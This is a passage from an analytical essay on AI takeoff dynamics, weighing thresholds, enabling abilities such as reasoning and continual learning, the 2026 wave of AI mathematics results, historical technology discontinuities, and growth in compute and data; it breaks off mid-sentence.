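In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few underlying dimensions accounted for most of the variation in benchmark scores across about 100 public models. Supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves when plotted against these dimensions, and curves fitted to weaker models predicted the scores of stronger ones fairly well. This method works for tasks that already exist and that weaker models have attempted, so it can't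 locate a threshold for a task that nobody has thought to test.

More recent work suggests that some thresholds have no fixed position. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small networks that differed only in their random starting values. They trained the networks on tasks such as counting and addition, then tested them on longer sequences than those used in training. At some network sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that mastered the task and one that largely failed. Larger networks were more likely to be in the successful group.

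Suppose successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs 10 percent, and that the chance of success rises with model size from 10 to 50 to 90 percent. The average score then rises steadily from 18 to 50 to 82 percent. But a laboratory that trains one model at each size sees only 10s and 90s, and where the jump falls depends partly on luck. Frontier developers can't afford to train their largest models hundreds of times, so they would struggle to distinguish an unlucky run from a model below a threshold. This randomness also weakens the comparison between a leading laboratory and a follower, since two laboratories using the same compute and recipe could see the jump at different sizes.

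Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that scores rarely jump from chance to above 90 percent. This is reassuring about the most extreme surprises, but it is weaker evidence against a rise from 5 to 50 percent, which could be enough to change what people use a model for.

### Loss levels and groups of abilities

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made a bolder version of the claim about loss in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding advances in AI, and published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's own models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the data as the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. Pachocki associated particular levels of loss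 with groups of new abilities, which KIberblick lists as follows.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them today.

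Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese article on Pachocki's post, reports that OpenAI had been trying its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions started to appear one after another in a single chat thread. Because OpenAI had already been trying, a new interest in open problems can't alone explain the results.

A small change in loss could plausibly matter this much, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens in a program are easy to predict. If one token in a hundred requires real thought, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 4 to 2, the average falls by only 0.02.

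KIberblick points out that nobody knows the lowest possible loss either. If text is unpredictable enough that no model could get below 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.70, the same step removes two fifths. The same reduction in loss may therefore reflect very different gains in understanding.

But we can't tell from OpenAI's models whether lower loss caused the new abilities, because each newer model also had more reinforcement learning and other improvements. Any ability that first appeared in 2026 would coincide with some level of loss, even if something else had caused it. Du and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing models of different sizes at the same loss, but their largest model was small by current standards and their tests were much easier than research mathematics.

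Models with the same loss can also differ clearly in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was one of the models that Willison credited with crossing the line in coding, so the threshold that OpenAI's coding agents crossed in late 2025 was not a level of pretraining loss.

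In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov measured how much ability changes when loss stays the same. Ivanov fitted a linear formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. A model with a loss of 0.70 in 2028 would therefore probably be more capable than one with the same loss in 2027.

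The straight line accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. This is some evidence against large thresholds in general ability, at least over the range these models cover. It is weaker evidence against thresholds in particular abilities, because a jump in one benchmark has little effect on an index that combines dozens.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the loss scale. Pachocki's uncertainty about the next group of abilities supports the point. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that Anthropic can use loss to forecast the strength of a model after pretraining, but such a forecast is much less specific than one that the model will start solving open problems. The 0.76 level explains the mathematics results only in hindsight. A real test would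 be to predict, before the next training run, which abilities will appear at 0.70 and which will not appear until later.

### The mathematics results of 2026

The wave of mathematics results looks sudden. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in about six months. The previous record for a full year was four. The 32 also exceed the total for 1992 to 2025, so by the AI Impacts measure this is a discontinuity of more than three decades. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

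AI may have crossed a threshold in ability, in reliability or in cost. If the threshold was in ability, earlier models would have failed at these problems however often they tried. If it was in reliability, they would have succeeded occasionally, but too rarely for anyone to notice. If it was in cost, they could have found the proofs with enough computing power, but at a price nobody would pay.

When people can check the answers, they can retry until one is correct. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a solution costs *c*/*p* on average, so a tenfold rise in reliability lowers that cost as much as a tenfold fall in the price of each attempt.

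*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model behind OpenAI's largest release worked on about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9 percent. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. The paper's very rough estimate is $100 to $1,000 of computing per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is at most a few months' pay for a young mathematician.

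If an earlier model had cost the same to run but succeeded one hundredth as often, it would have produced about four results from the 4,000 problems, at $110,000 to $1.1 million each. Few people would have paid for that, and anyone who tried it on a few dozen famous problems would probably have seen only failures. A hundredfold rise in the success rate could then look like a new ability.

Computer-checked proofs help make a 9 percent success rate useful. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Without a way to sort good proofs from bad, mathematicians would have had to search thousands of failures for 372 results. A coding agent that failed at nine jobs out of ten would annoy its users, but mathematicians can ignore failed attempts if a computer identifies them.

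Some evidence suggests that older models could do more than people thought. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* examines an earlier discovery, in which an internal OpenAI model improved on a construction that mathematicians had thought was the best possible. A model already in use could make the same discovery. The article concludes that OpenAI needed controls to show that its newer model was more capable.

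The first success on a problem may come as much from more attempts as from a better model. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites evidence that the share of benchmark problems a model solves at least once grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. If developers recorded these rare successes, they could sometimes see a threshold in reliability coming.

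Costs are hard to trace over time because OpenAI has published little about its failures. In the summer of 2026, an internal version of Astra, its next major model, solved ten major problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the system generated the mathematical arguments, while people helped to prepare the manuscripts and formal proofs. Willison (2026) took the cost to be under $2,000 per solution, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The wording quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* could also mean $2,000 for all ten together. On either reading, finding the proofs was cheap, but the cost per solution including failures is unknown.

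The results suggest that the models improved at more than searching through examples. If they had only become fast enough to try huge numbers of examples, most of their successes would probably be counterexamples, where a single case refutes a general claim. Only 21 percent of the 372 results were counterexamples. djbinder found a similar share among AI solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly below the one-quarter share among human mathematicians' solutions over the previous decade.

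The hardest results may well reflect new ability, even if reliability and cost explain most of the others. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function, whose zeros are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros in a region where earlier mathematicians had ruled them out in only a thin part. The proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than the usual three hours of computing. A model from 2024 seems very unlikely to have found it at any realistic price.

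Many problems can also become solvable at once because they are similarly difficult. An earlier AI system solved a well-known problem by a route that experts had missed. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Daniel Litt guessed that the system had been lucky, but also that such cases would turn out to be "not that rare". Suppose the difficulty of the 4,000 problems follows a bell curve, and each new model can handle problems half a standard deviation harder than the last. If the latest model can solve 370 of them, the three before it could solve about 10, 40 and 140, and the next would solve about 820. Most of the 370 problems would be ones that no earlier model could solve, even though the latest model improved by the same amount as the others.

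The wave probably came when the models crossed a threshold in usefulness as they became more reliable and solutions became cheaper. The hardest problems probably also required new ability. Researchers could check this by giving an older model the same 4,000 problems and prompts and seeing how many it solves as the budget grows. Outsiders can't yet do this properly, because OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

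## Enabling abilities: one missing skill that holds back the rest

Anyone who explains a jump by an enabling ability has to name the ability the AI system lacked and show that its absence was holding back skills the system already had. In a comparison quoted on Issa Rice's wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that removing a few simple gears that make up 2 percent of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by much more than 2 percent.

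The claim that AI is like this machine has four premises: general competence needs several skills that can't substitute for one another, one of those skills is far behind the rest, a small change can supply it, and the other skills are already good enough to be very useful once it arrives. Someone who thinks each premise is 70 percent likely, and treats them as independent, should put the probability that all four are true at about 24 percent.

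### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of a lot of work. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that many kinds of production fail if any one step fails, and named the theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. AI Impacts considers what this would mean for AI. To replace a person, a system must reach some minimum at every skill the job needs, and by then it will probably be far better than people at several of those skills.

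AI Impacts replies that a new technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them. Take the earlier research assistant, which scored 0.9 at coding and reading but 0.2 at memory. If a researcher keeps notes for it, raising its memory to 0.7, the pair performs at 0.7 long before the assistant can remember well by itself. When the assistant's own memory reaches 0.9, performance rises by only 0.2. This works less well with a thousand assistants, because a thousand researchers would have to keep notes. A missing skill may therefore have little effect on the quality of AI's work but greatly limit how much of it people can use.

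As for the second premise, several skills may be missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It says that language models have made no progress on any of them, which is hard to reconcile with agents that now work for hours without a fatal mistake. But if even three of the six still hold AI back, solving one won't make AI much more capable.

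A jump is still possible even if the list is long, because one of the problems has to be solved last. Suppose researchers solve the six problems at random times over 30 years. The average gap between the fifth solution and the sixth is 30/7, or a little over four years. During those years only one piece is missing and everything else keeps improving, so adding that piece could have a large effect. A long list of missing pieces is therefore a good argument against an early jump but a weaker one against a late jump.

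The wiki's evidence for the third premise includes an argument by the researcher Wei Dai. He reasons that John von Neumann's brain must have had much the same architecture as an ordinary professor's and couldn't have had separate improvements to many parts, so a few design tweaks might turn a mediocre AI researcher into a brilliant one. The genetic evidence makes this less convincing. In 2018, Savage and colleagues compared the genes of 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with differences in intelligence, each with a tiny effect. Von Neumann may have inherited a great many small advantages. AI developers can combine many small improvements too, but they usually find them one at a time.

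The fourth premise is the hardest to check in advance, because nobody can see how good the other skills are while the missing skill holds them back. It is easier to examine abilities that AI systems already have.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic documented the best-understood case in 2022. A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Much of this ability seems to depend on induction heads, the copying components that form suddenly early in training.

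An induction head depends on an earlier component. Suppose a story mentions a character called Ada Quill, and "Ada" appears again a page later. The earlier component has labeled each word with the word before it, so "Quill" carries the label "Ada". The induction head searches for words with that label, finds "Quill", and makes it more probable as the next word. A network with one layer can't do this, because the second step uses the output of the first. In larger networks, similar components also match things that are similar but not identical, which may be how a model continues a list of English words and their French translations.

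Olsson and colleagues measured the effect by comparing a model's loss at the 50th token of a text with its loss at the 500th, where it has more context to use. Before the change, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token, which means the model gave the correct token at most 16 percent more probability there than at the 50th. Afterward, the loss was about 0.4 nats lower, which corresponds to 49 percent more probability. The change took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens.

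They also supplied the missing part directly, by altering the network so that information about the preceding token was available from the start. One-layer networks then went through the change too, and larger ones went through it earlier. In small networks, switching off the induction heads removed most of the ability to learn from the prompt. The evidence for large networks is mostly correlational, but this is still among the best demonstrations of an enabling ability available.

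It tells us less about takeoff. Only the amount of training changed, so the driver was a threshold. Every ordinary Transformer with two or more layers crosses that threshold in the first hours or days of training, so crossing it can't explain why AI progressed faster in one year than in another.

The public noticed the ability in 2020, when GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples. In the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant estimates that GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend on a standard test of text prediction. Another replies that its impact had nothing to do with that test. They may both be right, since a model can be slightly ahead of the trend at predicting text and still be the first that people can instruct by example.

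### Step-by-step reasoning

A Transformer does about the same amount of computation for every token it produces. If it must answer a long multiplication immediately, it has to do all the work in one pass through its layers. If it first writes out the partial products, it gets another pass for each token and can read its earlier results. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that just adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of one of OpenAI's models from 18 to 79 percent on a set of arithmetic word problems.

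Reinforcement learning made this much more effective. The models write long attempts at problems, the grader checks the final answers, and the models learn to check their work and abandon approaches that aren't working. When OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o.

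Lorica compares GPT-4o, which scores 127 on the capabilities index, with o3, which scores 149. The difference shows how much this kind of reasoning can add without better pretraining. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147 and says that models without this kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year. The difference of 20 to 22 points therefore equals between three and four years of progress at that rate, and OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

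The gain came in stages. Epoch AI scores o1-mini, from September 2024, at 137 and the full o1, from that December, at 143. o3 followed in April 2025. The steps from GPT-4o onward are about 10, 6 and 4 points, though the first is approximate because the scores come from different versions of the index. By the AI Impacts measure, the largest single step was a discontinuity of about a year and a half. A crude version of this enabling ability had been available since 2022 to anyone with the right prompt.

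The rest of the model may already have been good enough. Pachocki says that the other methods used in modern AI are mostly "*harnessing*" intelligence that comes from pretraining, and experiments on open models support this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and its score on the same mathematics exam rose from 16 to 71 percent. Yue and colleagues (2025) then gave several base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

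This supports the fourth premise but makes the "missing ability" look less like an ability. If the base model can already find the answer once in a hundred tries, training has mainly made it more reliable. The same may be true of many of the mathematics results of 2026. Yue and colleagues' result may not apply to the much longer training runs that developers have done since.

There are two more reasons not to credit reasoning with all 22 points. Kaplan points out that reinforcement learning also teaches a model other things, including how to write code and be a helpful assistant. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify as it has in mathematics and programming. A general ability to reason should help a model judge a business plan about as much as it helps with algebra. If the gains are concentrated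 where a computer can check the answer, the supply of training tasks was probably part of the cause.

Still, reasoning training is the strongest recent case for the missing-piece argument. It is a leading explanation for the acceleration in general ability in 2024. Mowshowitz also concludes from OpenAI's loss figures that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

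### Continual learning and long-term memory

Many people who think AI still lacks one key ability think it is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed after release. The model can use anything in its context window, the text it can read at once, but it loses whatever it worked out there when that text is gone. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners. Each student plays once, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play well just from reading the notes.

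Continual learning is unusual among the candidates because a system that has it could learn the others. Its developers wouldn't need to find and fill each gap themselves, so adding continual learning might be enough even if several skills are missing.

Copies could also share what they learn. Suppose a person learns one useful lesson each working day, or about 10,000 in a 40-year career. A thousand copies of an AI system that pool their lessons would collect as many in ten days. Patel thought such a system might become superintelligent fairly quickly without further advances in algorithms. But the calculation overestimates how much the copies would learn, because those doing similar jobs would learn many of the same lessons. More copies also wouldn't speed up some lessons, such as finding out whether a drug prevents heart disease, which takes years.

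One of the two main ways to give a model lasting memory is to store notes outside the model and put the relevant ones into its context window later. Google's 2025 ReasoningBank has an agent write down general strategies after both successes and failures, then look them up for similar tasks. The notes don't harm the model's other skills, but the agent has to find the right note and act on it, which is not the same as having practiced the task.

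The other way is to change the model's numbers. In 2025, researchers at MIT built a system called SEAL that reads a new text, writes its own training material from it, and trains on that material. Its accuracy on questions about the text rose from 33 to 47 percent when it had to answer without the text in front of it. But the same numbers hold old and new knowledge, so each update can damage what the model learned before. SEAL did worse on earlier texts as it studied more, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

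Even a gradual reduction in forgetting could have a sudden effect. Suppose a system learns one day's worth of lessons each day and keeps a fraction *k* of its total from one day to the next. Its experience levels off at

1 / (1 − *k*)

days' worth, the same formula as for the chain reaction. At 90 percent retention it never has more than 10 days of experience. At 99 percent it can build up 100 days, and at 99.9 percent 1,000, which is about four years in a job. A developer who improved retention steadily might go from an assistant that is always in its second week to an experienced colleague within a few model generations. In that case the missing ability would arrive by crossing a threshold, without any breakthrough.

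As of late 2026, publicly known systems have useful but limited versions of this. Agents can write notes, summarize their own work and search old conversations. It isn't clear how much these limits hold them back. As far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, the models that have solved famous problems in mathematics did so without lasting learning from one problem to the next. But a mathematical problem can usually be stated in full on a page or two, while many jobs depend on knowing a particular company and its customers. The second premise therefore looks weaker for mathematics than for most office work.

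Recent progress also has other explanations. In The Transcript Desk's 2026 interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the OpenAI researcher attributes the feeling of sudden progress to models becoming reliable enough to be practical, OpenAI's own use of AI, and reinforcement learning on real-world work. The interview covers continual learning separately. If a strong form of continual learning does arrive, it will be added to systems that are already very capable, so a large effect is more plausible than it was in 2023.

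### A simple core algorithm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects something much larger to be missing. In *Foom and Doom* (2025), he argues that people have learned to do particle physics and run companies although evolution never prepared them for either, and that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has a fairly uniform structure. He infers that a fairly simple learning algorithm accounts for most of these abilities, that nobody has discovered it yet, and that it would be much more powerful than today's language models while needing much less computing power.

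Language models get much of their ability from imitating text that people wrote. This gives them a gradual path, because even a poor imitation of an expert can be useful. A learner that doesn't imitate has to work everything out for itself. Until it is quite good at this, existing language models outperform it at everything, so hardly anyone pays attention. Once it can work out human knowledge unaided, there is little to stop it from going further. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, or at most three years for ten researchers.

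AI Impacts considers a similar argument, which it calls "one algorithm", and lists some reasons to believe it, such as that human intelligence evolved relatively quickly and that the mental moves needed to play the board game Go might be most of what other thinking requires. It objects that people have invented many simple things before and large jumps were rare. It adds that we may already have the algorithm. If it is deep learning, the remaining work is mainly on hardware and adjustment, and there is no reason to expect a future jump from discovering the algorithm.

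The Transformer is the nearest thing to a test. It was a simple idea that researchers could describe in a few pages in 2017, but getting from there to a chatbot that most people had heard of took more than five years and enormous amounts of computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that other improvements to the learning algorithm have raised efficiency perhaps tenfold since 2018. It also notes that nanochat, a recent open program, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the training cost. If the tenfold estimate is right, the remaining factor of about 60 came from cheaper hardware, better data and other changes. These numbers are rough, because the essay was written quickly by someone who doesn't claim expertise in the subject. They suggest that large advances in learning algorithms are rare, but we can't infer much from that about how large the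 next one could be.

Byrnes can fairly reply that you would expect a method that imitates people to improve slowly, as the Transformer did. But then no amount of gradual progress in language models would count against the theory. The main evidence for the theory is the brain, and nobody knows how much of the brain's ability comes from one algorithm and how much from the many specialized parts around the cortex.

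Better language models raise the level that a new kind of learner must reach before it attracts attention, so it could stay obscure for longer and then seem to appear suddenly. But AI systems that prove major theorems would already exist by then, and they could study the new algorithm and help other laboratories copy it. Its lead would probably be smaller and shorter than if someone had found it in 2020.

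### The dispute over small ideas

Paul Christiano's objection applies to all of these candidates. In a discussion with Ngo and colleagues that followed up on debates in 2021, Christiano gives two reasons to doubt that a small idea will have a large and immediate effect. First, making any technology valuable generally takes a lot of work. Second, larger potential rewards usually attract more people to the search, and the more people have already searched an area, the more work it will probably take to do much better. Christiano considers this a very strong pattern in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

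Two bicycle makers, the Wright brothers, built the first practical airplane, which seems to be a counterexample. Christiano thinks they could do this because they had few competitors, and that they had few competitors because the first airplanes were worth so little. By the time aircraft mattered to the economy, an industry had spent decades improving them. On this view, people will have and use weaker versions of any important AI ability before they have a strong one.

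In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky agrees that weaker versions of a transformative AI will exist first, but he doesn't think they will matter. He points out that a nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before the first one became critical. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these weren't airplanes that flew 80 percent slower. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights needn't have 95 percent of the final system's ability, or even 10 percent of its impact. Yudkowsky's main example is the chimpanzee, which has most of the human brain's design but has never built anything like a spaceship. Whether human evolution supports his argument depends partly on how much language and culture contributed to human abilities.

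Yudkowsky also says that Christiano's conclusion requires more than "it often takes a lot of work." It also requires that several parties will invest around $10 billion before anyone reaches the important ability, and that they will get large benefits along the way because there are no big thresholds.

The protein-folding program AlphaFold, which Yudkowsky mentions, shows how both descriptions can fit one case. Researchers score predicted protein structures from 0 to 100 and informally treat about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. In the 2018 round of the field's main contest, DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored about 60 on the hardest proteins. In 2020 its successor scored 87 on the hardest and 92 overall. Christiano can say that a weaker version came two years earlier and everyone in the field knew about it, while Yudkowsky can say that biologists could often use the stronger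 version in place of experiments but couldn't use the weaker one that way.

They therefore disagree more about how useful prototypes will be than about whether any exist. A prototype's usefulness depends on what the missing ability does. Even a poor memory is of some use to an assistant, so people will build products around it and spend money to improve it. A learner of the kind Byrnes describes might be useless until it is nearly finished.

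The record since 2021 has mostly favored Christiano. Several companies invested far more than $10 billion and earned large revenues from models well short of human ability. Reasoning models came in steps, and DeepSeek published a competitor to o1 within about four months of o1's announcement. This is the pattern Christiano expects from a crowded field. It is weaker evidence about ideas these companies aren't pursuing, because they all train large language models and so mostly explore similar ideas.

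### Large jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts studied how often technologies jump, using data on 38 trends such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if it remained a jump under other reasonable ways of extending the trend. An early count found around five jumps worth more than ten years of progress. By 2020, AI Impacts had found ten events with large, robust jumps and 53 others with jumps that were smaller or less certain.

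Four of the ten show how different the causes can be. The last column applies this report's three drivers to them.

| Advance | What jumped | Size of the jump | Likely driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 years | More money and iron (environmental change) |
| Nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | More than 100 years | Aircraft range passed the width of the ocean (threshold) |
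| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | About 7,000 years | A new source of energy, with a critical mass (enabling discovery and threshold) |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | About 140 years | A new compound (enabling discovery) |

The *Great Eastern* required no major discovery. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, knew that as a ship gets bigger, its capacity for coal grows faster than the water's resistance, and he wanted a ship that could reach Australia without refueling. He found investors and built it. The ship lost money, and nobody launched a longer one for 41 years. The 400-year figure for the size of this jump assumes that ship size had been growing exponentially. If the growth rate was itself rising, the jump was little more than a decade.

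The best chemical explosives released less than twice as much energy per kilogram as TNT, while nuclear weapons released thousands of times more. The idea could be explained in a letter, but the United States needed several years and about $2 billion to make it work. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. Christiano's rule that valuable things take a lot of work held even here, although the jump in energy per kilogram was as abrupt as anything Yudkowsky describes.

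The superconductor most resembles a missing gear. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. From 1973 the record temperature was 23 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986, two researchers at IBM found a ceramic that worked at about 30 degrees. Many laboratories joined the search, and within a year one of them replaced the lanthanum in the ceramic with yttrium and reached 93. This small change had a large effect, although the weaker lanthanum version had come first. Engineers could cool the new material with cheap liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 degrees, but it was brittle and took many years to turn into useful wire.

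On average, AI Impacts found one large, robust jump per thousand years of each trend. If AI has ten important and independent measures, this rate implies about a 10 percent chance that at least one will make such a jump within ten years. This estimate is probably too high, because the researchers chose many of the trends after people suggested they contained jumps.

But a century of progress is a strange standard for AI. If time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a century is worth more than 300 doublings, and no model could improve that much at once. Such jumps are much easier for technologies that had been improving slowly. For AI, a jump worth three years could matter enormously, but it would not count among the 53 smaller cases, which had to be worth at least ten. The base rate is therefore poor evidence about jumps large enough to change a takeoff, though it is good evidence that technologies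 seldom depart sharply from their past trends.

People also disagree about whether the history of technology is the right comparison. In the discussion with Christiano, Rohin Shah, first author on Google DeepMind's paper about approximate continuity, starts from about a 5 percent chance of an unusual jump, as if one technology in 20 had made one. Shah would raise this if AI depended on something like the new physics behind nuclear weapons, but sees no reason to think the brain is a different kind of thing from a neural network. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replies that we can learn almost nothing about minds from steam engines and telescopes, and that the one case of general intelligence we know of took over the world. Bensinger compares Shah's method to standing in a bookstore and worrying that it might have no books, because most stores don't.

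Neither comparison seems good enough to use alone. There is only one human species, and its rise took far longer than any AI project. Shah's 5 percent is a starting point to adjust with evidence about AI itself, some of which is now available. AI Impacts wrote that it would consider jumps near AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been working to improve. The mathematics results of 2026 meet both conditions, since mathematicians had been trying to solve those problems for years. These results should raise anyone's estimate of how often AI progress will jump, but they give less support to the missing-piece argument, because greater reliability and lower cost can explain most of them.

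## Environmental change: compute, data and training tasks

People who favor an environmental explanation think AI improves mainly because developers give much the same kind of learner more compute, better data and more useful tasks, so they don't need to assume that it gains a missing ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Both are Transformers, and their designs look fairly similar. Yet if AI software became ten times more efficient each year, Ho's best guess for recent progress, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that design changes alone could explain a gain that large.

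This could be true of AI's steady improvement without explaining any speed-up, which would require some part of the surroundings to start growing faster.

### Compute

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

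Most of this growth comes from spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance as it did the year before. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year. Part of the extra money pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Developers will probably reach that limit around 2027. If runs had not become longer, growth would have been about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

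A scaling law shows what the compute buys. Adding a floor to the earlier formula, for the error that no model could avoid, gives

*L* = *E* + *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

Gundlach and colleagues found a floor *E* of 1.9 and an exponent *b* of 0.093 for their small Transformers. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained much larger models on different text in 2022, found an exponent of 0.154. Five times the compute multiplies the avoidable error by 5^(−*b*), which cuts it by 14 percent if *b* is 0.093 and by 22 percent if *b* is 0.154. Halving the avoidable error takes 2^(1/*b*) times the compute, or about 1,700 times with the lower exponent and 90 times with the higher one.

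| Yearly growth in training compute | Years to halve avoidable error (*b* = 0.093) | Years to halve avoidable error (*b* = 0.154) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (trend since 2020) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 3.6-fold (the same trend without longer runs) | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 2.5-fold (recent growth in the computing power of chips sold) | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| 1.49-fold (fixed budget, better chips) | 18.7 | 11.3 |

If budgets stopped growing, progress from compute would slow to about a quarter of its present pace. This is the most convincing argument for the environmental view, because it shows that AI progress could slow without researchers running out of ideas.

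Compute explains a speed-up less well. Training compute has followed roughly the same trend since 2020. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold per year afterwards, while general ability improved faster from late 2024. The 2023 surge could have had a delayed effect, because developers need time to install chips and train models on them. But Ho also notes that AI improved over about the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

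### Data

Better data lets a model learn more from the same compute. Developers once trained on web pages with little cleaning. They now filter the pages, adjust the mix of subjects, and add text written by existing models, called synthetic data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge, who runs the technical side of the AI company Zyphra, argued that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. He pointed out that the data-labeling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers.

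Revenue is evidence that developers value data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improves their models. Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model with a better training algorithm and many small design changes. The first text collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last used a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model from crawls of the whole web.

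Patel and Han trained a small model on each of the 49 combinations of recipe and text collection, using about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and trained others with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. They then calculated how much less compute each newer recipe or collection needed to reach a given score.

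At 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over six years, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

This share is meaningful because the two effects mostly added up. The simple formula

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data

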